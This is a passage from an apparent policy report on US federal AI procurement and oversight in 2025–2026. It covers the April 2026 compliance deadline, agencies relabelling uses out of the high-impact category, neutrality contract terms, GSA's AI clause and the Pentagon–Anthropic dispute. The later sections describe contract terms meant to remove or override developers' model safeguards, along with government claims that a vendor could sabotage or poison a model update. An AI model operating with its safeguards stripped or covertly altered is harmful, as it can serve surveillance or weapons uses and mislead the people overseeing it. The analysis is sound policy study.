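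Hiring has not filled the gap. Agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that called for AI skills in 2024, during a Biden-era recruitment drive, but only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and spring 2026. These figures come from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on job listings, AI inventories and interviews with technologists at eight agencies. Many of the 2024 recruits were still on probation when the cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss, though the number dismissed is unknown. Among fully deployed AI systems for which agencies disclosed the origin, 72% involved contractors, so the remaining staff have a lot of contractor work to oversee.

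Training could make up for some of this. GSA runs an AI training series and holds monthly meetings for staff across the government, but Brookings found that employees had little incentive to attend on top of their existing work. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff about data rights and still wanted more training on the relevant clauses.

Auditors found that the Pentagon lacked good information about how civilian job cuts had affected its operations. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026) warns contractors to expect slower awards, payments and audits. Staff losses may have less effect at civilian agencies, because OMB told them in July 2025 to make more of their common purchases centrally, through GSA. But someone at the agency using the system still has to notice when the vendor breaks a GSA clause.

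The remaining staff may also find it harder to insist on a safeguard. In February 2026 OPM completed a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career posts that influence policy. People in these posts lose most of their rights to appeal against dismissal. The category probably excludes ordinary contracting officers, but it might include a career chief AI officer who writes agency policy. That officer would then take a greater personal risk by refusing to approve a system the agency's leaders wanted.

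### The April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. The deadline was the clearest test yet of whether officials would follow the current rules. There is no government-wide count of how many uses complied. The nearest substitute is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies and checked their inventories soon after the deadline.

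| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices in place |
| Veterans Affairs | Entries on the practices for 90 deployed uses; withdrew four others from use |
| NASA | Said its one use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
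| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact; had not finished work on another |
| Energy | Relabelled both its deployed high-impact uses |
| GSA | Ended no uses; its inventory gave no risk levels |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No reply and no updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect. VA and the State Department withdrew uses, and several agencies published information that had been missing. But these are mostly the agencies' own statements, and a completed inventory entry doesn't prove that anyone did the testing well. The departments responsible for policing and immigration were among those that stayed silent. One of DHS's high-impact uses is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people from a photograph. DHS had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the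 Brookings Institution told reporters that this was no excuse for missing a deadline set a year earlier.

Inventories from before the deadline suggest that much work remained. Brookings found that agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, and that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about managing risk. Some agencies may have done the work without recording it. The inventories are also limited because agencies compile them themselves and the Pentagon and intelligence agencies don't contribute. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that entries are typically a single sentence, which tells the public very little.

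Inspectors general can examine what the inventories leave out. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), published in May after fieldwork from July 2025 to March 2026, found that the Agriculture Department had met the requirements to appoint an officer and to publish a strategy, a compliance plan and an annual inventory. But the department had failed to update its policies, write one for generative AI, or put the minimum practices in place by the deadline.

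USDA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) selected eight AI uses that might be high-impact and found that the department had not carried out or documented the required reviews. Of the department's 82 operational AI uses, 73 had started without the formal security approval that every department system needs. The OIG blamed a process that prioritized adopting AI over controlling it. USDA is one of the two agencies that have had the same chief AI officer since 2023, so continuity in that post was not enough to maintain the required practices.

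As a remedy, the department promised an AI checklist for every IT purchase. The checklist would confirm that staff had entered the AI use in the inventory and assessed its impact. The chief AI officer or a delegate would then approve or refuse the submission, which would give the officer a veto over purchases. OMB's rules do not provide this veto.

### How uses leave the high-impact category

Agencies have rarely used formal waivers. FedScoop found one in use at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived independent review of a document search tool. The department doesn't classify that tool as high-impact, so it may not have needed the waiver. The Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., had already written in their compliance plans that they expected to need no waivers.

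The low number of waivers could mean that the rules are easy to follow, but agencies also have a simpler way to avoid them. If an official decides that a use isn't high-impact, none of the minimum practices apply, and the agency avoids the yearly paperwork that a waiver requires. In the 2025 inventories, agencies listed 110 uses that fell into a presumed high-impact category but that officials had decided were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

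Many of those decisions depended on whether the AI's output was a "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told reporters that this can be very hard to judge when a system informs a human who then decides. She thinks the phrase confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. Immigration and Customs Enforcement excluded uses from the category on the grounds that the output was not a principal basis, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept similar uses in. The phrase dates from the 2024 rules, so the problem predates the rules that replaced them.

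In August 2026 OPM advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants generally isn't high-impact, even though federal hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. It reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data, examines the logic and adopts the result, the official supplies the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates can strongly influence who gets the job (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)).

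OPM's argument holds if the official reviews each case independently. An official with several hundred applications and a list of AI recommendations may not have time to do that. Testing the tool for errors would then be a sensible precaution, but it is one of the practices agencies can skip once they decide the use isn't high-impact.

Despite the relabelling, most high-impact uses have stayed in the category. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had flagged some of these as affecting rights or safety under President Biden, and they labelled 175 of those, or about 85%, high-impact under President Trump. They downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and gave eight uses the label for the first time. Officials apparently reached the same conclusion about most of the flagged systems under both administrations,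 which is some of the strongest evidence that practice carried over.

### Pressure to adopt quickly

General-purpose chatbots fit these rules poorly, because the high-impact category depends on a particular use and staff can use a chatbot for almost anything. Chatbots are also how many federal employees encounter frontier models. By 2025, more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to OMB's deputy director for management. Microsoft's Copilot was among the uses that the Energy Department relabelled as not high-impact.

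VA is an example of what can go wrong. Some of its clinicians used two chat tools available to them, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, in caring for patients. The department's inspector general examined this use between October 2025 and February 2026. The resulting *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026) treats it as high-impact, which would require testing before deployment and human oversight. VA's leaders, however, had compared the tools to a search engine. They had no reliable way to identify records written with AI if someone later discovered an error.

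VA was also piloting a separate tool that drafts clinical notes, and it had set up a way to collect feedback on that tool and detect patterns of mistakes. The department could therefore apply safeguards when it planned for a specific clinical use. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that inspectors concluded the leaders' "emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation influenced oversight decisions". VA accepted the recommendations, including one to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact. It had apparently left the chat tools out when it claimed in April to have met OMB's requirements.

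Rapid adoption has benefits that a count of missing safeguards doesn't capture. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 70% of OPM's staff use a language model, and that one employee has used AI to sort thousands of pages of training material while the agency merges 119 personnel systems into one. OPM has lost a third of its workforce, so it has good reason to want such help but also has fewer people to check the results.

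### Weak practice before 2025

The change of government explains only part of this. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025), a study of 266 agencies from the last month of the Biden administration, cites earlier assessments that found weak and inconsistent implementation of AI directives from 2019 and 2020. In one of these, from 2023, researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions the directives required, and nearly half of agencies had not published an inventory, Langevin notes. Compared with that, the 41 agencies that published inventories for 2025 are an improvement.

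Inspectors general have reached similar conclusions under both presidents. In early 2025, the DHS inspector general credited the department with appointing a chief AI officer and issuing guidance but wanted more action to ensure responsible use, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. That December, the Energy Department's inspector general found no department-wide framework for governing AI, MeriTalk reported.

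Career staff can also resist a policy by waiting for its sponsors to leave. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* suggests that employees who fear for their jobs may quietly block AI projects until technologists on short appointments move on. Officials who find a safeguard tedious could likewise stall it until its supporters leave.

The record so far supports a modest version of the second premise. Officials tend to continue a routine that has a deadline and a public output, whoever is president. Testing and monitoring are less secure because they need expert staff and are hard for outsiders to see. Agencies did them unevenly even when the White House was pressing for them. A safeguard would be more likely to last if the contract required the vendor to deliver something, such as a test report, by a fixed date, because an official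 would then only have to notice that it was missing.

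## How the same channel came to carry different aims

M-24-18, the Biden-era memorandum on buying AI, told agencies to obtain red-teaming results from vendors of general-purpose chatbots and encouraged them to ask about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In December 2025 OMB used the same contracting route when it suggested that agencies ask vendors about red-teaming, but this time as a protection against biased output.

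The third premise of the argument for procurement is that whatever persists is still a safeguard. The contract terms of 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence so far on this premise, because the Trump administration used its predecessor's purchasing tools to pursue its own aims for AI.

### Two principles for language models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It covers the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy and sets out two "unbiased AI principles":

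- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). OMB's memorandum on carrying out the order, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), leaves out the reference to DEI and gives the aim as reliable output free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas".

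An agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public's questions has good reason to want accurate answers and to avoid presenting a private company's politics as its own. Truth-seeking is close to an ordinary quality standard, but neutrality is harder to write into a contract because people disagree about which judgements are ideological.

M-26-04 relies mainly on disclosure. For every LLM they buy, agencies must request four things from the vendor:

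- the acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report output that violates the principles

An agency that needs more assurance can ask for enhanced disclosure, but Vought tells agencies to focus such requests on actions "directly relevant to the Principles". He also advises them, where practicable, not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. The table compares his terms with those that M-24-18 set for enterprise-wide contracts.

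| Subject | M-24-18 (2024) | M-26-04 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | General-purpose generative AI in enterprise-wide contracts | Any LLM an agency buys |
| Training | Vendor must document data, computing power and architecture | Agency may ask about steps that affect factual accuracy, and about any training done abroad |
| Red-teaming | Vendor must document the results | Agency may ask how the vendor uses it against bias |
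| Harmful output | Vendor must follow best practices to prevent it | Agency may ask which outputs the safety filters restrict |
| Outside rules | None | Agency may ask what the vendor changed to comply with other governments' regulations |

The newer memorandum covers more purchases but requires less information about dangerous capabilities. Its enforcement provisions are also stronger. Agencies should label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. That label may also increase the vendor's risk of liability under the False Claims Act.

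M-26-04 took effect without the long delay built into M-24-18. Any LLM solicitation or order issued after 11 December 2025 had to include the new terms. Where practicable, agencies were also to add them to existing contracts before exercising the next option. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

Unless OMB's director decides otherwise, the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, 12 days before OMB's statutory duty to issue guidance on AI contracts ends. The executive order would remain in force.

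National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Models under a free open-source licence are exempt too, but agencies should still check them before use. The memorandum doesn't cover AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own administration.

### The Energy Department and the Pentagon

The Department of Energy issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) on 8 May, eight weeks after OMB's deadline for updated policies. The acquisition letter gives contracting officers a clause to insert and goes well beyond political neutrality.

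Before the department issues a solicitation, the office that wants the AI must assess its effects on civil rights, privacy and cybersecurity, among other things. The chief AI officer must agree in writing before a contract for a high-impact system is awarded, a veto like the one the Agriculture Department has promised. This requirement may have little effect for now, because the department has relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses.

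The clause requires vendors to document known failures and correct systematic errors at no extra cost. They must also give advance written notice of changes to training data, safety policies or content moderation that are reasonably likely to affect "factuality, neutrality, or safety". On request, they must describe their red-teaming before deployment and their monitoring afterwards. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or terminate the contract.

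One term requires vendors to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and provide summary results on request. This revives a version of the vendor discrimination tests that OMB dropped in 2025. The requirement is odd in a clause implementing an order against "woke AI", but the department's procurement staff may have read "bias" the way most AI testers do.

The letter remains in effect until the department cancels or replaces it, so the clause could outlive the OMB memorandum behind it. But the letter does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department has promised separate guidance for those contracts.

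The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline. John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, told acquisition leaders that compliance was mandatory but let them adapt the wording to each purchase. According to Harper, the package has three templates: a form on which the buying office selects the disclosures it wants, language for solicitations, and language for contracts. Two Pentagon offices buying the same model could therefore ask its developer for different information.

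### GSA's clause, from March to October

GSA's AI clause, 552.239-7001, could affect more purchases than either department's terms. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, GSA intends the clause for its government-wide contracts, including the Schedule through which agencies order Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

GSA released the draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, soon after the government's break with Anthropic over limits on military use, as Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule within weeks. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, and would have barred the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. GSA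 added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the clause would probably have mainly affected usage policies and filters outside the model.

Many of the protections developers place on their models are discretionary policies of this kind. The draft would have required vendors to tell the government when their guardrails weakened, but it would also have barred some of those guardrails from applying to government requests.

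Another term would have required vendors to implement OMB's new AI directives "to the maximum extent possible" when the government asked. A later White House could therefore have changed a vendor's duties during the contract, either to demand more testing for dangerous capabilities or to remove restrictions.

Vendors objected strongly enough that GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and put off adding the clause to the Schedule. CGP (2026), a coalition of companies that sell to the government, argued that the clause could apply to any product containing some AI. It proposed dividing uses into three tiers. The clause would have exempted incidental uses, such as AI embedded in office tools, and workflows that only support the contractor's work. It would still have covered AI that directly produced what the government was paying for or made decisions.

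GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), cited the complexity of the issue and invited comments until 3 August. The draft had a new title about safeguarding data within LLMs and removed or softened several of the terms that vendors disliked most. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a retreat from the "any lawful" licence, protection for trade secrets, a cap on liability, and a chance for the vendor to fix a problem before the government terminates for cause.

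The second draft still covered companies far down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that the draft would apply to developers and operators with no direct government contract. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers publish their models for anyone to download and may not know that a federal contractor is using them.

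GSA received more than 75 comments on the rule over the summer. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. CGP complained that the draft still departed from common commercial practice, which it thought was inconsistent with the administration's aim of adopting commercial AI.

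Civil liberties groups had a different concern. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology jointly objected in writing to the "unbiased AI principles" because they worried that officials could use vague language about ideology to put political pressure on vendors. Companies disliked the same language, partly because they could not tell how to comply with it.

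GSA announced the final clause on 28 September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describe most of the changes. The table follows the main terms from the first draft.

| Term | March draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Final: only when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
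| Licence | "Any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals under the vendor's discretionary policies | June: narrower licence |
| American-only components | Foreign AI and foreign components banned | June: move towards risk-based screening of foreign ownership. Final: contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models |
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to meet both principles, with DEI named as a dogma | Final: reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity; the ban on building in ideological judgements is gone |
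| Flowdown | Contractor answers for every company that provides or operates the AI | June: applies by role, through the whole supply chain. Final: only subcontractors that handle government data |
| Liability | Reasonable cost of removing the system if the vendor breaches the principles; no cap | June: cap added. Final: cap of 25% of the affected order |
| Precedence | Clause overrides conflicting vendor terms | Final: kept, and expressly covers terms that users accept by clicking |

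Will's account of the changes after June does not mention the licence, so the narrower version probably still stands. The precedence term matters for safety as well as price, because the clause can override a vendor's acceptable use policy. It does so only where the two conflict, so much depends on how broad the government's licence is.

Some changes closely match what particular commenters asked for. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations should follow the data rather than "the model's authorship", and the final flowdown term depends on whether a subcontractor handles government data. At the July listening session, Tillipman proposed a test for when records of an agency's AI use should be protected, and GSA adopted a very similar one. GSA's version covers, for example, queries that together suggest what an office is working on, even if no single query does.

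The exemption for open models applies only to fully open ones, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Most well-known open models come with weights alone, so contractors must still pass the foreign-control terms down to any subcontractor that supplies one and is covered by the clause.

Most reactions to the final clause expressed relief. Will quotes Tillipman as saying "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the neutrality language, which she considered technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement, but warned that an administration could still interpret "objectivity" broadly to pressure a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thought several terms might still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

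GSA presents the clause mainly as protection for government data, and a spokesperson said the revisions were meant to reduce duplicative burdens and make the clause more workable commercially. GSA's March draft already barred vendors from training on government data and required them to delete it when the contract ended. The final clause lists "fine-tuned model weights" among the things a vendor must delete, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends parts of the clause to private buyers.

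GSA has not yet made the clause a formal regulation. It issued the text as a class deviation, which contracting officers could use at once and which took effect on 19 October, and scheduled it for a Schedule update on 6 November. Rulemaking with public comment is to follow, but Will reported in October that the dates were unknown, and Zava still described it as a future step on 27 November. GSA does not plan to publish a marked-up comparison of its deviations with the old rules. In a July version of the memorandum that now contains the clause, GSA (2026) suggests that readers use AI tools to compare the texts.

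### Four terms that work as safeguards

The final clause focuses on data, but four of its terms could help an agency catch or respond to unsafe behaviour in a model.

A vendor must notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes output less truthful. The notice must explain the change, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm the vendor found. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the vendor identifies the problem, so the term gives no advance warning. An agency could use a weakened model for weeks before anyone at the vendor noticed. The Energy Department's clause is better in this respect because it requires notice before the change. Under both clauses, the vendor is the first to judge whether a change is serious enough to report.

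A contractor also has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. In the March draft, the 72-hour deadline was for security incidents. The June draft would have required notice of any known failure to comply, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), so GSA has since limited the duty to more serious cases. The 2024 memorandum's incident-reporting term also set a 72-hour deadline, but it applied to serious malfunctions whether or not the vendor had broken a rule. If a chatbot gave a user dangerous medical advice, that could have been an incident under the memorandum but might not be a violation of GSA's clause.

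The government can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it. The tests may cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. This is probably the most useful of the four terms for safety, because an agency doesn't have to rely on the vendor's description of its product. The clause is also easy to redirect, because the government chooses what to test for. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing for bias but told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

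Testing in this way requires the vendor's cooperation and technical staff, whom many agencies lack. Under the March draft, vendors "must provide" the tools for automated testing, but the final clause requires only best efforts.

The government can suspend use of an LLM "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with performance problems. The new wording lets an agency stop using a model at the first sign of danger, before proving that anything is wrong. It also lets officials suspend a model because they dislike its answers or its maker. A suspension affects only the government's use, so a model with a dangerous flaw would remain available to everyone else.

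Two further terms make these four more practical. Before replacing a model, vendors must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new one alongside the old for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If a system acts in several steps and records them, the vendor must supply a summary of those steps. The clause acknowledges that this summary is not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

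### Whether neutrality terms could later serve safety

Suppose that in 2029 an official wants to know whether a chatbot her agency uses could help someone make a biological weapon. Her right to find out would depend on the terms her predecessors put in the contract.

| Contract terms | What she could do |
|---|---|
| Only what M-26-04 requires at minimum | Read the model card, which may or may not cover the risk |
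| M-26-04's enhanced disclosure | Ask about red-teaming for bias; a vendor could refuse questions about weapons as irrelevant to the principles |
| The Energy Department's clause | Ask the vendor to describe all its red-teaming before deployment |
| GSA's clause | Run her own tests for the risk, and suspend use if the results worry her |

The official would not need to negotiate new terms under the Energy or GSA language, because it is general enough to cover a risk its drafters may not have had in mind. A vendor could argue that the Energy clause's title, "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles", limits it to bias. But the red-teaming term has no such limit, and the notice-of-changes term mentions safety separately from neutrality.

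Even M-26-04 allows agencies, in a footnote, to use vendors' disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, if the solicitation includes relevant scoring factors. An agency could therefore, without any change in OMB policy, give credit for a model card with thorough tests of dangerous capabilities.

There are good reasons to expect less. Frontier developers already publish usage policies and system cards, so the minimum disclosures give agencies little that isn't already public. Vendors' neutrality tests also reveal little about other risks. A common method is to ask a model matching questions about politicians from each party and compare the answers, and a model can pass that test while giving detailed help with a pathogen. Like the 2024 incident-reporting term, the disclosures cover only the product an agency has bought.

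The same information could also help an administration that wanted weaker safeguards. Under enhanced disclosure, agencies can ask which outputs a vendor's safety filters restrict and what the vendor changed to comply with non-federal regulations. A developer that added a protection because of California's SB 53 might have to identify it to a federal government that opposes state AI laws. Officials could then ask for a version without that protection, or buy from a competitor that never added it.

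The third premise therefore holds only in part. General wording about testing, notice and documentation can outlast its original purpose, and the next administration can decide what to use it for. More specific wording is harder to repurpose but easier to remove. M-24-18 listed specific dangers for agencies to ask about, and OMB dropped the list within seven months.

The neutrality terms may be vulnerable for the same reason. They come from an order with "woke" in its title, which a Democratic president would have an incentive to revoke early. If officials then deleted every clause written under it, they would lose useful rights to test models and to be told about weakened guardrails. GSA has already shown how to avoid that loss. Between June and September 2026, it removed most of the neutrality language from its clause but kept the March draft's testing and notice terms in the final text.

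## Who sets the limits on use, the buyer or the developer

The government, as the buyer, places conditions on the developer, such as testing rights, incident notices and bans on training with government data. Developers also limit what the buyer can do, and some of these limits are safeguards too. For example, a developer's acceptable use policy may forbid customers from using its model to spy on people or build weapons, and the policy applies to a government customer unless the two sides agree otherwise.

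| | Buyer's conditions on the developer | Developer's limits on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual form | Clause drafted by an agency | Usage policy, filters, or the model's own training |
| Example | Hand over red-teaming results | No mass surveillance of Americans |
| Who notices a breach | The agency, if it has the staff | The developer, if it can see how the customer uses the model |
| How it ends | The agency stops asking for it | The developer drops it, or the agency buys elsewhere |

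An agency's purchasing power can help it impose conditions on a developer and also remove the developer's own limits on use. GSA tried to remove such limits with the "any lawful" licence in its March 2026 draft. The Pentagon had already gone much further in a dispute with Anthropic that the courts have not yet settled.

### The 2025 contracts

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest account of what followed, and Judge Rita Lin based it mostly on undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had access to Claude Gov, models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200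 million.

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. The Pentagon's version had much weaker monitoring. The software gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The company also couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

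Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These two restrictions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

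### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to AI. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

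Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei was concerned about surveillance partly because he thought AI allowed kinds that existing law was not written to address. He objected to autonomous weapons because he believed Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

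On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. OMB had also used contract language in 2024, to seek red-teaming results.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government.

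Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but argued that some uses of AI undermine democratic values and that others are beyond what the technology can safely do.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

President Trump responded the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

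Civilian agencies acted at once. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform, and a State Department official told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

Hegseth's formal decision, dated 3 March, was narrower than his announcement. It excluded Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. Hegseth based it on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

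### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different supply-chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation and the president's ban | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
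| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | Mainly to punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic refused its contract terms |

By August the government had largely abandoned its first argument, that Anthropic could interfere with models already on Pentagon systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. At a hearing on 30 July, its lawyer also conceded that the designation gave Hegseth no authority beyond the procurements the law covers, Lawfare reported.

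Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair process. But she did not protect the two restrictions. Her March injunction states that it "does not require the Department of War to use Anthropic's products", and in August she again accepted that the department could choose its vendors. In her view, the department could stop buying Claude because of the restrictions but could not try to cripple the company for defending them in public.

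The appeals court sided with the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding of "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems posed a risk the law covers. On the speech question, the majority held that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to agree to contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

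The September ruling is the more worrying of the two for a developer that wants to keep limits on its model. Any customer can reject terms it dislikes, but this ruling also lets the Pentagon treat the resulting distrust as a security risk and exclude the developer from contractors' work on Pentagon systems. Anthropic argues that this gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

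### What rival developers accepted

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because Anthropic's competitors were willing to sell. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later the two sides added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

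OpenAI also said it would keep control of its own safety software. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, but the Pentagon can in fact loosen OpenAI's weapons term by rewriting its own policy, because the term depends partly on that policy.

Press reports in February said that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. Google reportedly did much the same in April. According to reports, its agreement states that the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

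OpenAI's and Google's terms suggest that a developer could still get wording on both subjects, as long as the government kept the final decision. Anthropic's restrictions would have applied even to uses the government considered lawful.

### Where matters stand

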